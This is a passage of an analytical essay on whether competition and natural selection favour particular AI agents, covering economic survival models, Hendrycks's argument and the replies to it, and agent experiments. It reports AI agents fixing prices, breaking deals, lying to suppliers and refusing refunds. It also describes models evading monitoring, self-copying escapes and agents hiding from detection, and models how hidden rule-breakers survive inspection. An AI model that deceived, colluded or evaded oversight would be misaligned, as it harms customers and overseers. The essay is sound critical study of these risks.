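Here $\beta_i$ is the agent's patience (at 0.95, it values consumption next period 5 percent less than consumption now), $p_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$, and $q_{ik}$ is the probability the agent assigns to it. The sum is zero for an agent with correct beliefs and grows as its beliefs get worse. Any agent without the highest index in the market ends up with almost nothing.

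An agent that thinks the coin is fair considers long runs with 60 percent heads very unlikely, so it sells claims on them too cheaply. Those are the runs that happen, so it has sold most of its future consumption. Its error worsens its score on the index by about 0.020.

But patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. If the mistaken agent has a $\beta$ of 0.98 and a correct one has 0.95, their indexes are about −0.040 and −0.051, so the mistaken agent eventually holds nearly all the wealth. If total resources stay constant, market prices then approach the values its beliefs imply and remain wrong.

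Markets can lose information even when they select the most accurate agent. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that agents with opposite biases may be more accurate together than the best of them is alone, and that a market in which only one survives loses that added accuracy.

Incomplete markets can reverse the result. In Blume and Easley's example, two equally patient traders can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, while the other thinks it will triple their money. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and ten periods after the two have equal wealth, the better-informed trader has less than 2 percent of the total. The better-informed trader would win if he could bet against the optimist's forecast, but no such bet is available.

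Fast enough economic growth can also change which agents survive, because agents that mind less about consuming little now and much later will save more. If the economy grows 5 percent a period, Blume and Easley's reasoning implies that an agent that thinks the coin is fair and values consumption by its square root would outlast an equally patient agent that knows the true odds and values consumption by its logarithm.

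None of these results depends on what the agents want to consume. In the model, an agent that spends its wealth on hospitals would fare the same as one that spends it on paper clips if they were equally patient, equally well informed and equally willing to shift consumption over time. Competition for wealth mainly favors goals whose owners are more patient.

### Firms that pay their owners too much

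Waiting to pay out money also helps firms survive, because the money they keep protects them from a run of losses. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) model a firm whose earnings vary randomly around a positive average. The manager decides how much to pay the owners and how much to keep, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, with later ones discounted, and prove that a firm maximizing it will eventually fail.

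Under the profit-maximizing policy, a firm pays its owners nothing until its capital reaches a certain level, then immediately pays out anything above that level, because the owners value the money more than the little safety it would add to the firm. Since the firm's capital never rises above this level, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it all up. Dutta and Radner show that the expected time until the firm fails is finite, however much capital it starts with.

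A firm that pays out a steady amount below its average earnings may survive forever. If it starts with capital $y$, earns $m$ a year on average with variance $v$, and pays out $w$ a year, its chance of never failing is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/v}.$$

Take a firm with $100 million in reserve that earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If it pays out $8 million a year, it has a 63 percent chance of lasting forever. If it pays out $5 million, the chance is 92 percent.

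In the model, investors will fund a firm that doesn't maximize their returns if it has a better project than most. If investors can get $1.10 of value per dollar elsewhere and the firm could produce $1.30, it can offer them $1.10 and still have room to build up reserves. Investors could insist on maximum profit only if there were enough equally good firms to take all their money. Dutta and Radner conclude that the selection argument holds only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. AI companies come closer to meeting this condition than steelmakers, since software takes seconds to copy, but rivals can't copy a company's chips or customers as fast.

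If some of the new firms in every generation can survive forever, they will eventually outnumber the profit maximizers, but this may take a very long time. Suppose 100 firms start each year, of which 90 maximize profit and last 20 years on average, while the other 10 never fail. The number of profit maximizers levels off at 1,800, so the firms that never fail need 180 years to reach the same number. Their investors may not wait that long. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that a firm holding a lot of cash may attract a takeover, which could limit how much it accumulates.

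People seem to value survival even when it costs them money. In the laboratory experiment *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, participants kept too much cash when the most profitable policy carried a high risk of bankruptcy. The design ruled out ordinary risk aversion as the explanation.

### Winning by harming a rival

When there are only a few competitors, a firm can also get ahead by making its rivals poorer. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power may be more likely to outlast its rivals if it gives up some profit, provided they lose even more.

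Suppose two mines sell the same mineral and have no costs. The price per ton is $120 minus the total number of tons they sell. If each sells 40 tons, the price is $40 and each earns $1,600. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. But if one sells 50 tons, the price falls to $30. That mine now earns $1,500, which is $100 less than before but $300 more than its rival.

If investors then support only the more profitable mine, the mine that maximized its profit will close. If the second mine copies the first instead, the price falls to $20 and both earn $1,000, so the behavior that spreads has made both mines poorer.

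Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so a developer might gain from weakening its rivals, by selling its models below cost or hiring away their engineers, even if it never earns the money back. Weakening a rival would matter little among hundreds of small mines, because no single mine could move the price much. The outcome depends on whether investors and customers reward profit or rank. A developer that only needs to cover its costs can survive in second place, but if investors fund only the leader, competition favors trying to beat rivals over trying to earn as much as possible.

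### Who keeps an AI agent's earnings

These models assume that investors own what they earn, which is not true of most AI agents. If a travel-booking program saves its user $300 on a flight, the user keeps the $300. The program gets no extra computing power unless someone decides to run it more often. Its growth therefore depends on its principal's decisions, so the growth condition favors whatever traits lead the principal to copy it.

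Suppose a firm tries out two kinds of purchasing agent. One saves the firm $100 a day. The other saves $110 but spends $20 of it on a backup copy of itself. If the firm compares what it receives after that spending, $100 and $90, it will make more copies of the first kind, because paying for its own survival makes the second more expensive. But if the firm judges its agents by the savings they report and overlooks the spending, it will copy the second kind. The firm copies whichever agents score best on its measure, and these may be useful, flattering or merely good at hiding costs.

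The principal's measure also determines which attitude toward risk spreads. Take a thousand agents that stake everything on the 60 percent coin and a thousand that stake 20 percent, each with a separate coin and a separate budget. After five bets, their results as multiples of the original budget are as follows:

| What the principal compares | Agents that stake everything | Agents that stake 20% |
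|---|---|---|
| Best result | 32 | 2.5 |
| Average result | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Middle result | 0 | 1.1 |

A principal that copies the best performer or compares averages will pick a reckless agent, even though more than 90 percent of the reckless agents have lost everything. Only a principal that compares the typical agent of each kind will pick a cautious one.

Comparing averages can be sensible when the principal pools the money after every round and divides it equally among its agents. If a thousand agents bet on separate coins, about 600 will win each round, and the pool will grow by close to 20 percent. The principal can then use agents that take risks no independent agent would survive. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If they all bet on the same coin, the first tails wipes out the whole pool, and a principal that chose its agents after five lucky rounds would have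 no warning.

The theorems apply more directly to an agent that holds its own resources, for example by earning fees and paying for the computers it runs on. A firm that hoards cash deprives its owners of some profit, but this agent would have no owners to withdraw its surplus, so it could grow by reinvesting and accumulate reserves indefinitely. Over a long period, the survivors would tend to be patient, well informed and reluctant to spend, whether or not they were useful to anyone beyond their paying customers.

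For wealth to determine which AI agents survive, people would first have to give up control of the agents' money. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Newspapers later described it as a millionaire because of the digital tokens its admirers sent it, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet. As long as somebody in Ayrey's position can take an agent's money or shut it down, wealth alone won't keep the agent running if it displeases that person.

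### Whether values survive in the long run

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what might happen if nobody remained in such a position. He argued that unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate everything people value, even if technology kept advancing and no single disaster occurred. Art, humor, play and love take time and resources. People may have evolved some of these activities because they displayed qualities that were hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. If future minds can prove their abilities with less time and effort, those that skip the displays and work all the time will have more resources to expand.

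In a second scenario, minds that run on computers replace parts of themselves with standard modules bought from specialists. Each replacement makes them more efficient, but eventually there may be no conscious being left to benefit from what society still produces and invents. Bostrom presented both scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts. He argued that if the world were heading toward either outcome, preventing it would require a "singleton," a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could restrain the competition.

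*Evolution & Freedom*, a forum post about the claim that money maximizers must win in the long run, is less pessimistic. It argues that there is no special reason why a future shaped by intelligent beings should end in money-maximizing, since they might abandon the market altogether. It also describes the peacock's tail as a kind of freedom, since creatures subject to natural selection still influence how they evolve. This is a fair objection to treating any outcome as inevitable. But abandoning the market takes coordination, which Bostrom thought a singleton would have to provide.

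Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a different reason for hope in "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" (2019). Suppose AI systems with their own goals control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. A group of people with the same resources as the AI systems could use a similar strategy to gain influence and decide later what to do with it. If people divide into 99 such groups, each should expect to end up with about as much influence as the AI systems. People would then keep about 99 percent on average, so competition would not remove their values.

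On this view, people who love art can save and invest exactly as a money maximizer would, then spend the proceeds on art once the competition is over. The argument fits the survival index, which depends on an agent's patience and beliefs but not on its taste in consumption. If it is right, Bostrom's hard-working minds would beat only people who insist on enjoying themselves now.

Most people do insist on that to some extent. They need food and housing, want to see their children grow up, and would rather not wait a thousand years for a concert. Suppose people's wealth therefore grows 4 percent a year and AI systems' wealth grows 5 percent. By the same arithmetic as for firms with competing decision rules, the AI systems would need about 480 years to catch up from 1 percent. That leaves a lot of time to agree on rules, such as a tax on accumulated wealth. If the AI systems' wealth grew 30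 percent a year instead, they would catch up in only about 21 years.

Attitudes toward risk also complicate matters. A person who thinks twice as many hospitals are twice as good may prefer to stake everything on a favorable bet, as the expected-wealth maximizer does. She could copy a more cautious rival, but she would do worse on average by her own standards. Christiano's conclusion is about the average outcome each group should expect, which may be very different from the outcome it will probably get.

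Christiano called the idea an assumption and spent most of the essay on ways it might fail. An AI system that doesn't need to breathe or eat can threaten people in ways that they can't threaten it. People's values may also be easier to manipulate than the AI's. Most importantly, people can match the strategy only if their AI systems work as well for them as the rival systems work for themselves. If developers know how to build AI that is good at making money but not AI that can be trusted to hand the money over, the 99 percent can't copy what the 1 percent is doing.

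## Natural selection among AI systems

An AI system can multiply without owning anything if people find it useful, because they run more copies of it and its developer bases the next version on it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this is a form of natural selection and may become a dominant force in AI development. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior in nature, so he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish too, even if some developers manage to build unselfish ones.

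### Hendrycks's argument

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions under which any population evolves by natural selection, whether or not it has genes. Individuals must differ (variation). Later individuals must resemble the ones they came from (retention). And some kinds must leave more successors than others (differential fitness).

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want AI for different jobs, so there will be many kinds. Developers usually modify what they already have, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse successful designs, datasets and training environments. Customers copy some systems far more than others. The forum post *The Selfish Machine* rejects his conclusion but agrees that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a line of descent and that the market constantly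 weeds out unsuccessful AI.

Hendrycks then imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. He expects the second agent to generally do better because, although it may seldom break the law, it can do so whenever that would help.

This argument uses the same reasoning as the superset proof about agents and tools, and both hold only if the agent uses its extra options well. Suppose an agent gets 200 chances a year to gain $1,000 by breaking a rule, and its owner must pay $500,000 each time a regulator catches it. Breaking the rule is profitable only if the probability of being caught is below 1 in 500. If the probability is 1 in 100, an agent that breaks the rule every time gains $200,000 a year and costs its owner an average of $1 million in penalties.

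Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others. Such behavior requires no selfish intention. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother mate again sooner. Males that spared the cubs would leave fewer descendants, so the killing persists even though no lion is trying to spread his genes.

An AI system could spread by being useful, but also by seeming more useful than it is. If two systems do equally good work, the one that has become entangled in its owner's daily operations is likely to last longer, because it is harder to switch off.

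This definition covers a lot of harmless behavior. Hendrycks says an AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, but by that standard a mechanical loom was selfish too. Such a system may do exactly what its owner wants. The loss of control he fears requires a narrower kind of selfishness, in which a system spreads by deceiving or overruling its owner. The agent that breaks the law for its company's benefit is ruthless but not selfish in this narrower sense, because it still serves the company.

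Hendrycks also cites the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, in a way that is much harder to follow, and developers discovered some of their language models' abilities only after release. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but not of selection for selfishness, because AlphaZero didn't spread by deceiving anyone.

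### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports his use of Lewontin's conditions with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If $z_i$ is the trait of individual $i$, $w_i$ the number of successors it leaves (its fitness), $\bar w$ the average fitness, and $\Delta z_i$ the average difference between the individual and its successors, then

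$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how the trait changes between individuals and their successors.

Suppose half of all copies of an AI agent follow strict limits and leave 1.0 successors each, while the other half follow loose limits and leave 1.2. Let $z$ be 1 for a loose copy and 0 for a strict one, so that its average is the loose share. Average fitness is 1.1, and the covariance is $0.6 - 1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. If successors follow the same limits as their predecessors, the second term is zero and

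$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{0.05}{1.1} \approx 0.045.$$

Fifty strict copies leave 50 successors and 50 loose copies leave 60, so the loose share rises from 50 to 54.5 percent (60 of 110) in one generation.

If the developers find and correct a tenth of the new loose copies, the second term becomes $0.5 \times 1.2 \times (-0.1) / 1.1$, or about −0.055. This outweighs the first term, so the loose share falls to 49.1 percent, even though loose copies still leave more successors.

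If the developers keep correcting the same fraction in every generation, the loose share eventually settles down:

| New loose copies corrected | Loose share after one generation | Loose share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100% |
| 5% | 51.8% | 70% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 40% |
| 20% | 43.6% | 0% |

The loose kind dies out if developers correct more than a sixth of the new loose copies in each generation. Which kind takes over therefore depends on how many loose copies developers correct, as well as on whether loose agents outperform strict ones. Hendrycks's verbal argument does not include a correction rate.

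Hendrycks stresses that AI generations can be very short, which makes correction harder. If users copy their agents every week but developers inspect them only every fourth week, the loose kind gains a factor of $1.2^4$, about 2.1, between inspections, so developers have to correct about 52 percent of the loose copies each time to eliminate them. Short generations also let a rare kind spread faster. Without correction, loose copies take about 25 generations to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. That is about six months if a generation lasts a week, but more than 12 years if it lasts six months.

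In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and Cowen couldn't see how verbal arguments justified that confidence when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Koopmans had made the same demand of economists who inferred maximization from survival.

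One thing Cowen wanted the model to include is that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He doubts that most of us want ruthless assistants, any more than we want ruthless employees. In the example, this could push the fitness of loose copies below 1.0, and their share would then shrink even without correction.

An AI agent can please its user while hurting other people. A landlord may be happy with an agent that overcharges his tenants for repairs, but not with one that overcharges him. Selection by users therefore works against agents that cheat their users, as long as the users notice, but it may favor agents that cheat other people.

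Cowen also adds contracts to the argument. Economists have shown that if a worker doesn't mind risk, an employer can get the best possible result by charging him a fixed fee and letting him keep everything he earns beyond it, which gives him every reason to make an effort. Cowen suggests that people might make similar arrangements with AI. If an AI shirked completely, people would stop investing in it, so selection would remove it. This idea is harder to apply than the first, because the AI must want the payment and own enough to pay the fee and bear a loss.

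### Breeders and wild populations

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

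Boudry and Friederich's main example is the dog. Dogs vary, inherit their parents' traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet the conditions as fully as wolves do. But people have bred many kinds of dogs to be gentle and obedient, and they often kill a dog that attacks someone or keep it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich find it misleading to say that a cocker spaniel's genes have cunningly manipulated people by giving it floppy ears, because a breeder's preferences already explain the ears.

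By one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify because most choose their own mates. AI systems qualify so far, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, but people still make those decisions.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe," because safety depends on what the breeder wants. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for being deadly while keeping full control over which ones it copied.

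In a market, many parties select among AI systems, and together they might produce something none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond to this worry by comparing AI with two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly through regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider unsafe. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics once predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards.

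These cases show that competition does not always favor unsafe technology. But airline customers have a reason to demand safety because they are on board if the plane crashes. An AI agent may harm strangers instead of its user, which gives the user less reason to demand a safe one.

Nuclear power also shows why the unit of selection matters. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think that excessive safety rules held the industry back. Boudry has written elsewhere that misplaced caution about nuclear energy caused tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. If that is right, reactors became safer while a more harmful source of energy kept some of the market. Similarly, if one kind of AI faces strict safety rules, customers could switch to another kind that the rules don't cover.

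Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in other ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and engineers don't understand its workings nearly as well as they understand the other two. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Those breeders sometimes got bad surprises, such as poisonous potatoes, but their ignorance didn't make their crops selfish.

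Boudry and Friederich think the danger comes if AI systems "go feral," which means copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that, over many generations, this could produce AI that seeks dominance and resists anyone who tries to switch it off.

Some doubt that even AI in charge of its own development would return to blind selection, since an intelligent system could plan its successors. That is plausible for a single system, but if several compete, each can plan carefully without controlling which of them wins, just as managers can plan without controlling which firms survive in the market.

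### Breeding for intelligence

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026), written by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that this is close to Boudry and Friederich's earlier distinction between domesticated and blind evolution. The disagreement is about whether breeders can stay in control.

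*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why breeding AI could make it harder to control, even though thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control. Farmers have selected animals for traits, such as giving more milk, that don't help them escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it deceive people and escape their control.

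The Price equation also covers traits that spread because they are correlated with the trait a breeder selects. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models, of which 50 score well on a test of ability. Ten of the high scorers and five of the low scorers would evade monitoring if they could. If the developer keeps only the high scorers, the share of models that would evade monitoring rises from 15 to 20 percent, even though the developer did not intend this.

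The result would be different if abler models were also better at following instructions. If only three of the 50 high scorers were evaders, the share would fall to 6 percent. Developers can also test for evasion directly. If they catch and discard half of the original ten evaders, five remain among 45 models, or 11 percent, which is lower than before any selection. So breeding for intelligence erodes control only if ability and evasion are correlated strongly enough to outweigh the effect of testing. Border collies are both intelligent and easy to train, but the comparison is limited because an AI system might work out what developers are testing for, which a dog can't do.

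The researchers also warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for the AI systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. These systems don't need to be intelligent to escape, just as the rabies virus can manipulate the behavior of mammals without any intelligence of its own.

Boudry and Friederich considered whether a selfish AI might hide its motives from its breeders. They replied that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that a Darwinian version would need deception to build up over many generations without the developers responding. The first reply does not apply to resistance, because a variant can pass a test by accident.

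Suppose strict copies each leave 1.0 successors and ordinary loose copies each leave 1.2, but inspectors discard half of the loose successors. That leaves 0.6 per loose copy, so the loose kind dies out. A rare third kind breaks rules only where the inspectors don't look. Each copy leaves 1.15 successors, and the inspectors discard 5 percent of them, which leaves about 1.09. If this kind starts as one copy in a thousand, it makes up half the population after about 78 generations.

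The example also supports the other part of Boudry and Friederich's reply, because 78 generations give the developers time to notice and change their tests. They wouldn't have to catch every hidden copy, since discarding just over 13 percent would be enough to make this kind start to decline. Müller and his co-authors want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete." Control that strict may be necessary if a single escaped system could cause a catastrophe, but it isn't necessary just to counteract selection.

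A population of self-copying AI systems can keep growing only if each system makes more than one copy on average before it is shut down. Suppose an escaped system makes a copy every ten days on average but runs for only five days before someone shuts it down. It leaves half a copy on average, so its line dies out after about two systems on average, including the original. If each system ran for 20 days, it would leave two copies on average, and the population could keep growing. Even a line that dies out is risky, because each copy might contain a change that makes it harder to find. But copying doesn't always produce changes. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they spread without evolving much.

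### The exchange of July 2026

In a July commentary on the PNAS paper, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks the paper overstates how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They find it alarming that their intuition about the threat agrees with Hendrycks's. But their paper draws on his argument, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

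Boudry replied in a newsletter piece, *What Does AI Want?*, that the precautionary principle tends to ignore the harm done by going without a new technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because it could cause blood clots, though COVID itself caused far more of them. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify special caution. How likely the catastrophe is would then matter, and the principle can't determine that.

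Müller and his co-authors argue that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, and that behavioral tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes this but says that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits.

The comparison with animal breeding is weaker at scale, because a dog breeder who misses a bad temper puts a few families at risk, while a developer who misses a fault may install it wherever the model is used. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would allow up to about 300 failures a day. This is a strong reason for caution about AI in general, but it applies equally to faults that have nothing to do with evolution.

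Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The researchers acknowledge that these abilities didn't evolve, but say the abilities could make the ecosystem scenario possible. One reader of Boudry's newsletter made a similar point about the agents that broke into Hugging Face that month and created a swarm of short-lived workspaces to avoid detection. Selection would have required the agents that hid best to leave more successors than the others, but OpenAI paused training instead.

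Both sides support keeping self-replicating agents out of the open environment. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators can't enforce this distinction until somebody says how to measure it. They propose checking each system for five things: the ability to create new copies, traits that the copies inherit, variation in those traits, pressures that favor some variants, and access to the outside world. They also want developers to record each agent's ancestry and forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own.

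### Whether AI systems have interests of their own

Eric Drexler reached conclusions similar to Boudry's some months earlier. Drexler (2025) explains in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that biological evolution selects whole organisms, and an animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on. All of its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select parameters, designs, datasets and training methods according to how well the resulting system does its tasks. Whether a particular system continues to exist isn't part of the test, so he sees no reason to expect a basic drive for self-preservation by default.

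Language models can still act as if they had a drive to preserve themselves, because they learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, finds that imitating these people explains reported self-preserving behavior better than any drive of the AI's own, and says nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would produce such a drive. But imitation supplies variants that resist being switched off, and if those variants last longer, selection could make them more common regardless of why they resist.

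If users give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, and the developer trains the next model on those ratings, then successful flattery affects the next model. Boudry therefore goes too far in concluding that a language model's deception is only apparent because nothing about the model's future spread depends on whether it fools anyone. This feedback is weaker than selection in nature, and it rewards pleasing people more than surviving.

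Drexler worries most about this loop. He compares AI to domestic animals, which breeding made more useful to people and less fit for the wild. He expects selection to favor systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want. He says social media programs that maximize users' time on a site already do this, and he blames them for addiction and polarization. These programs have no plans of their own, and nobody has lost control of them in the usual sense.

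### What the next generation inherits

Selection requires traits to persist from one generation to the next, and how much an AI system passes on depends on how its successor is made. An exact copy of a model inherits all of its traits, and a customized version inherits most of them. A new model trained from scratch inherits none of the old model's weights, only what the developer reuses, such as the design and training data. A rival company's model may inherit only a single published idea.

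Hendrycks counts all of these as retention, since the Price equation requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next. That is correct, but selection has much less effect when the resemblance is weak. In the earlier example of strict and loose agents, without any corrections, suppose only half of the new copies take after their predecessors, while the others get their habits from a fixed set of training data that makes half of them loose. The loose share then rises from 50 to 52.3 percent in one generation and levels off below 55 percent instead of approaching 100.

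Copying between companies weakens lines of descent further. Birds evolved feathered wings that bats will never inherit, as Drexler points out, but an AI developer can adopt another team's invention as soon as it is published. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when lineages mix this much. A useful idea may spread even faster, but the rest of the system no longer has to spread with it. If a ruthless sales agent succeeds because it remembers customers' past orders, a rival can copy the memory and leave out the ruthlessness.

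A rival can copy the trait that made an agent successful, without copying another trait that came with it, only if it knows which one caused the success. If it instead trains its own model on the agent's conversations, it may copy both. Some traits can even pass through data that seem unrelated to them. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so such traits should pass more easily between one company's models than between companies.

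Inheritance could be strongest in the parts of an agent outside the model. Rana and Singh list an agent's instructions, memories and tools among the things that can persist, and they cite a system that revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. If a user copies such an agent because it did a good job, the new copy starts with everything the old one had written down. These agents would then combine variation, exact inheritance and generations of a few days, long before the developer trains another model. The developer could still change their behavior by replacing the underlying model, except where users have downloaded that model and run it on their own machines.

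## Experiments in which AI agents compete

Researchers have studied competing AI agents in three ways. Some train a model toward a score, some copy the highest-scoring agents into the next round, and others tell an agent to make as much money as it can and watch what happens. Only the second method is selection between agents. Training changes a single model, and prompting shows how a model behaves today but not whether that behavior would spread.

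### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The texts were based on 1,024 real products, 1,024 political candidates and 1,024 news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. Afterward, El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content.

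The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method behind the 14 percent rise, the trained Llama model won 55.9 percent of comparisons against the untrained version. Its share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. In two of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches, the share was the same before and after training.

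The result for Qwen's social media posts is much stronger. After training on the audience's comments, the model won 57.5 percent of comparisons, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent (about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024). The same training, however, made Llama's posts slightly more popular and also more truthful. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading pitches and populist statements still became more common on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not. Training for approval can therefore make a model less honest, even one instructed to stay truthful, but it doesn't do so reliably.

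Deception also explains little of the gain in sales. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, these pitches would account for only about 0.3 of Llama's 5.9 extra percentage points. The rest came from pitches that GPT-4o labeled honest. Human judges also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. A seller could presumably discard the misleading pitches and keep nearly all the extra sales, so competition would give sellers little reason to keep using them. In Qwen's posts, disinformation could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 extra points, so a publisher that removed it might lose more of the gain.

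El and Zou's design reproduces persistence, because training stores what worked, and stability, because the audience never changes. It also measures advantage, and they describe the process explicitly. But only the messages from one model vary, and a model doesn't gain copies or customers by winning or disappear by losing.

### Rival vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests how well AI agents run businesses. In its main test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them dishonest. Each model gets five runs, each starting with $500, and its score is its average final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another.

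OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in an Arena round in July 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. According to a TechCrunch report that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

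If three machines share 300 customers equally at $2.15, each earns $65. If one charges a cent less and attracts every customer, it earns $192 and the others earn nothing.

Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Sol's lead over Opus 5 was so small that another round might have reversed their order. Opus 5 had joined the price agreement, although Anthropic described it at about the same time as the least deceptive of its recent models.

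Other rounds give conflicting evidence on whether misconduct pays:

- In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the solo ranking with an average of just over $8,000 and formed a price cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported.
- In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with honest tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* takes this from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5.
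- Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but earned less both alone and in the Arena.
- Claude Fable 5 went back to the old habits. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how it invented a cheaper offer to put pressure on a supplier and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Even so, it underperformed, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*.

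Honest and dishonest agents have each won some competitions and lost others. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, and a model could win despite lying if it forecasts demand well. Testing whether lying helps an agent win would require running the same model many times, both with and without lying.

The Arena includes a variety of agents and measures which have an advantage, but it does not let winners grow or eliminate losers. Sol's victory did not give it a second machine or remove Kimi K3 from the next round. Because agents are scored on money, an agent's pursuit of money is weak evidence that it has a goal of its own. It is more troubling that some agents used so many dishonest methods to pursue the assigned goal.

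### Copying the winners

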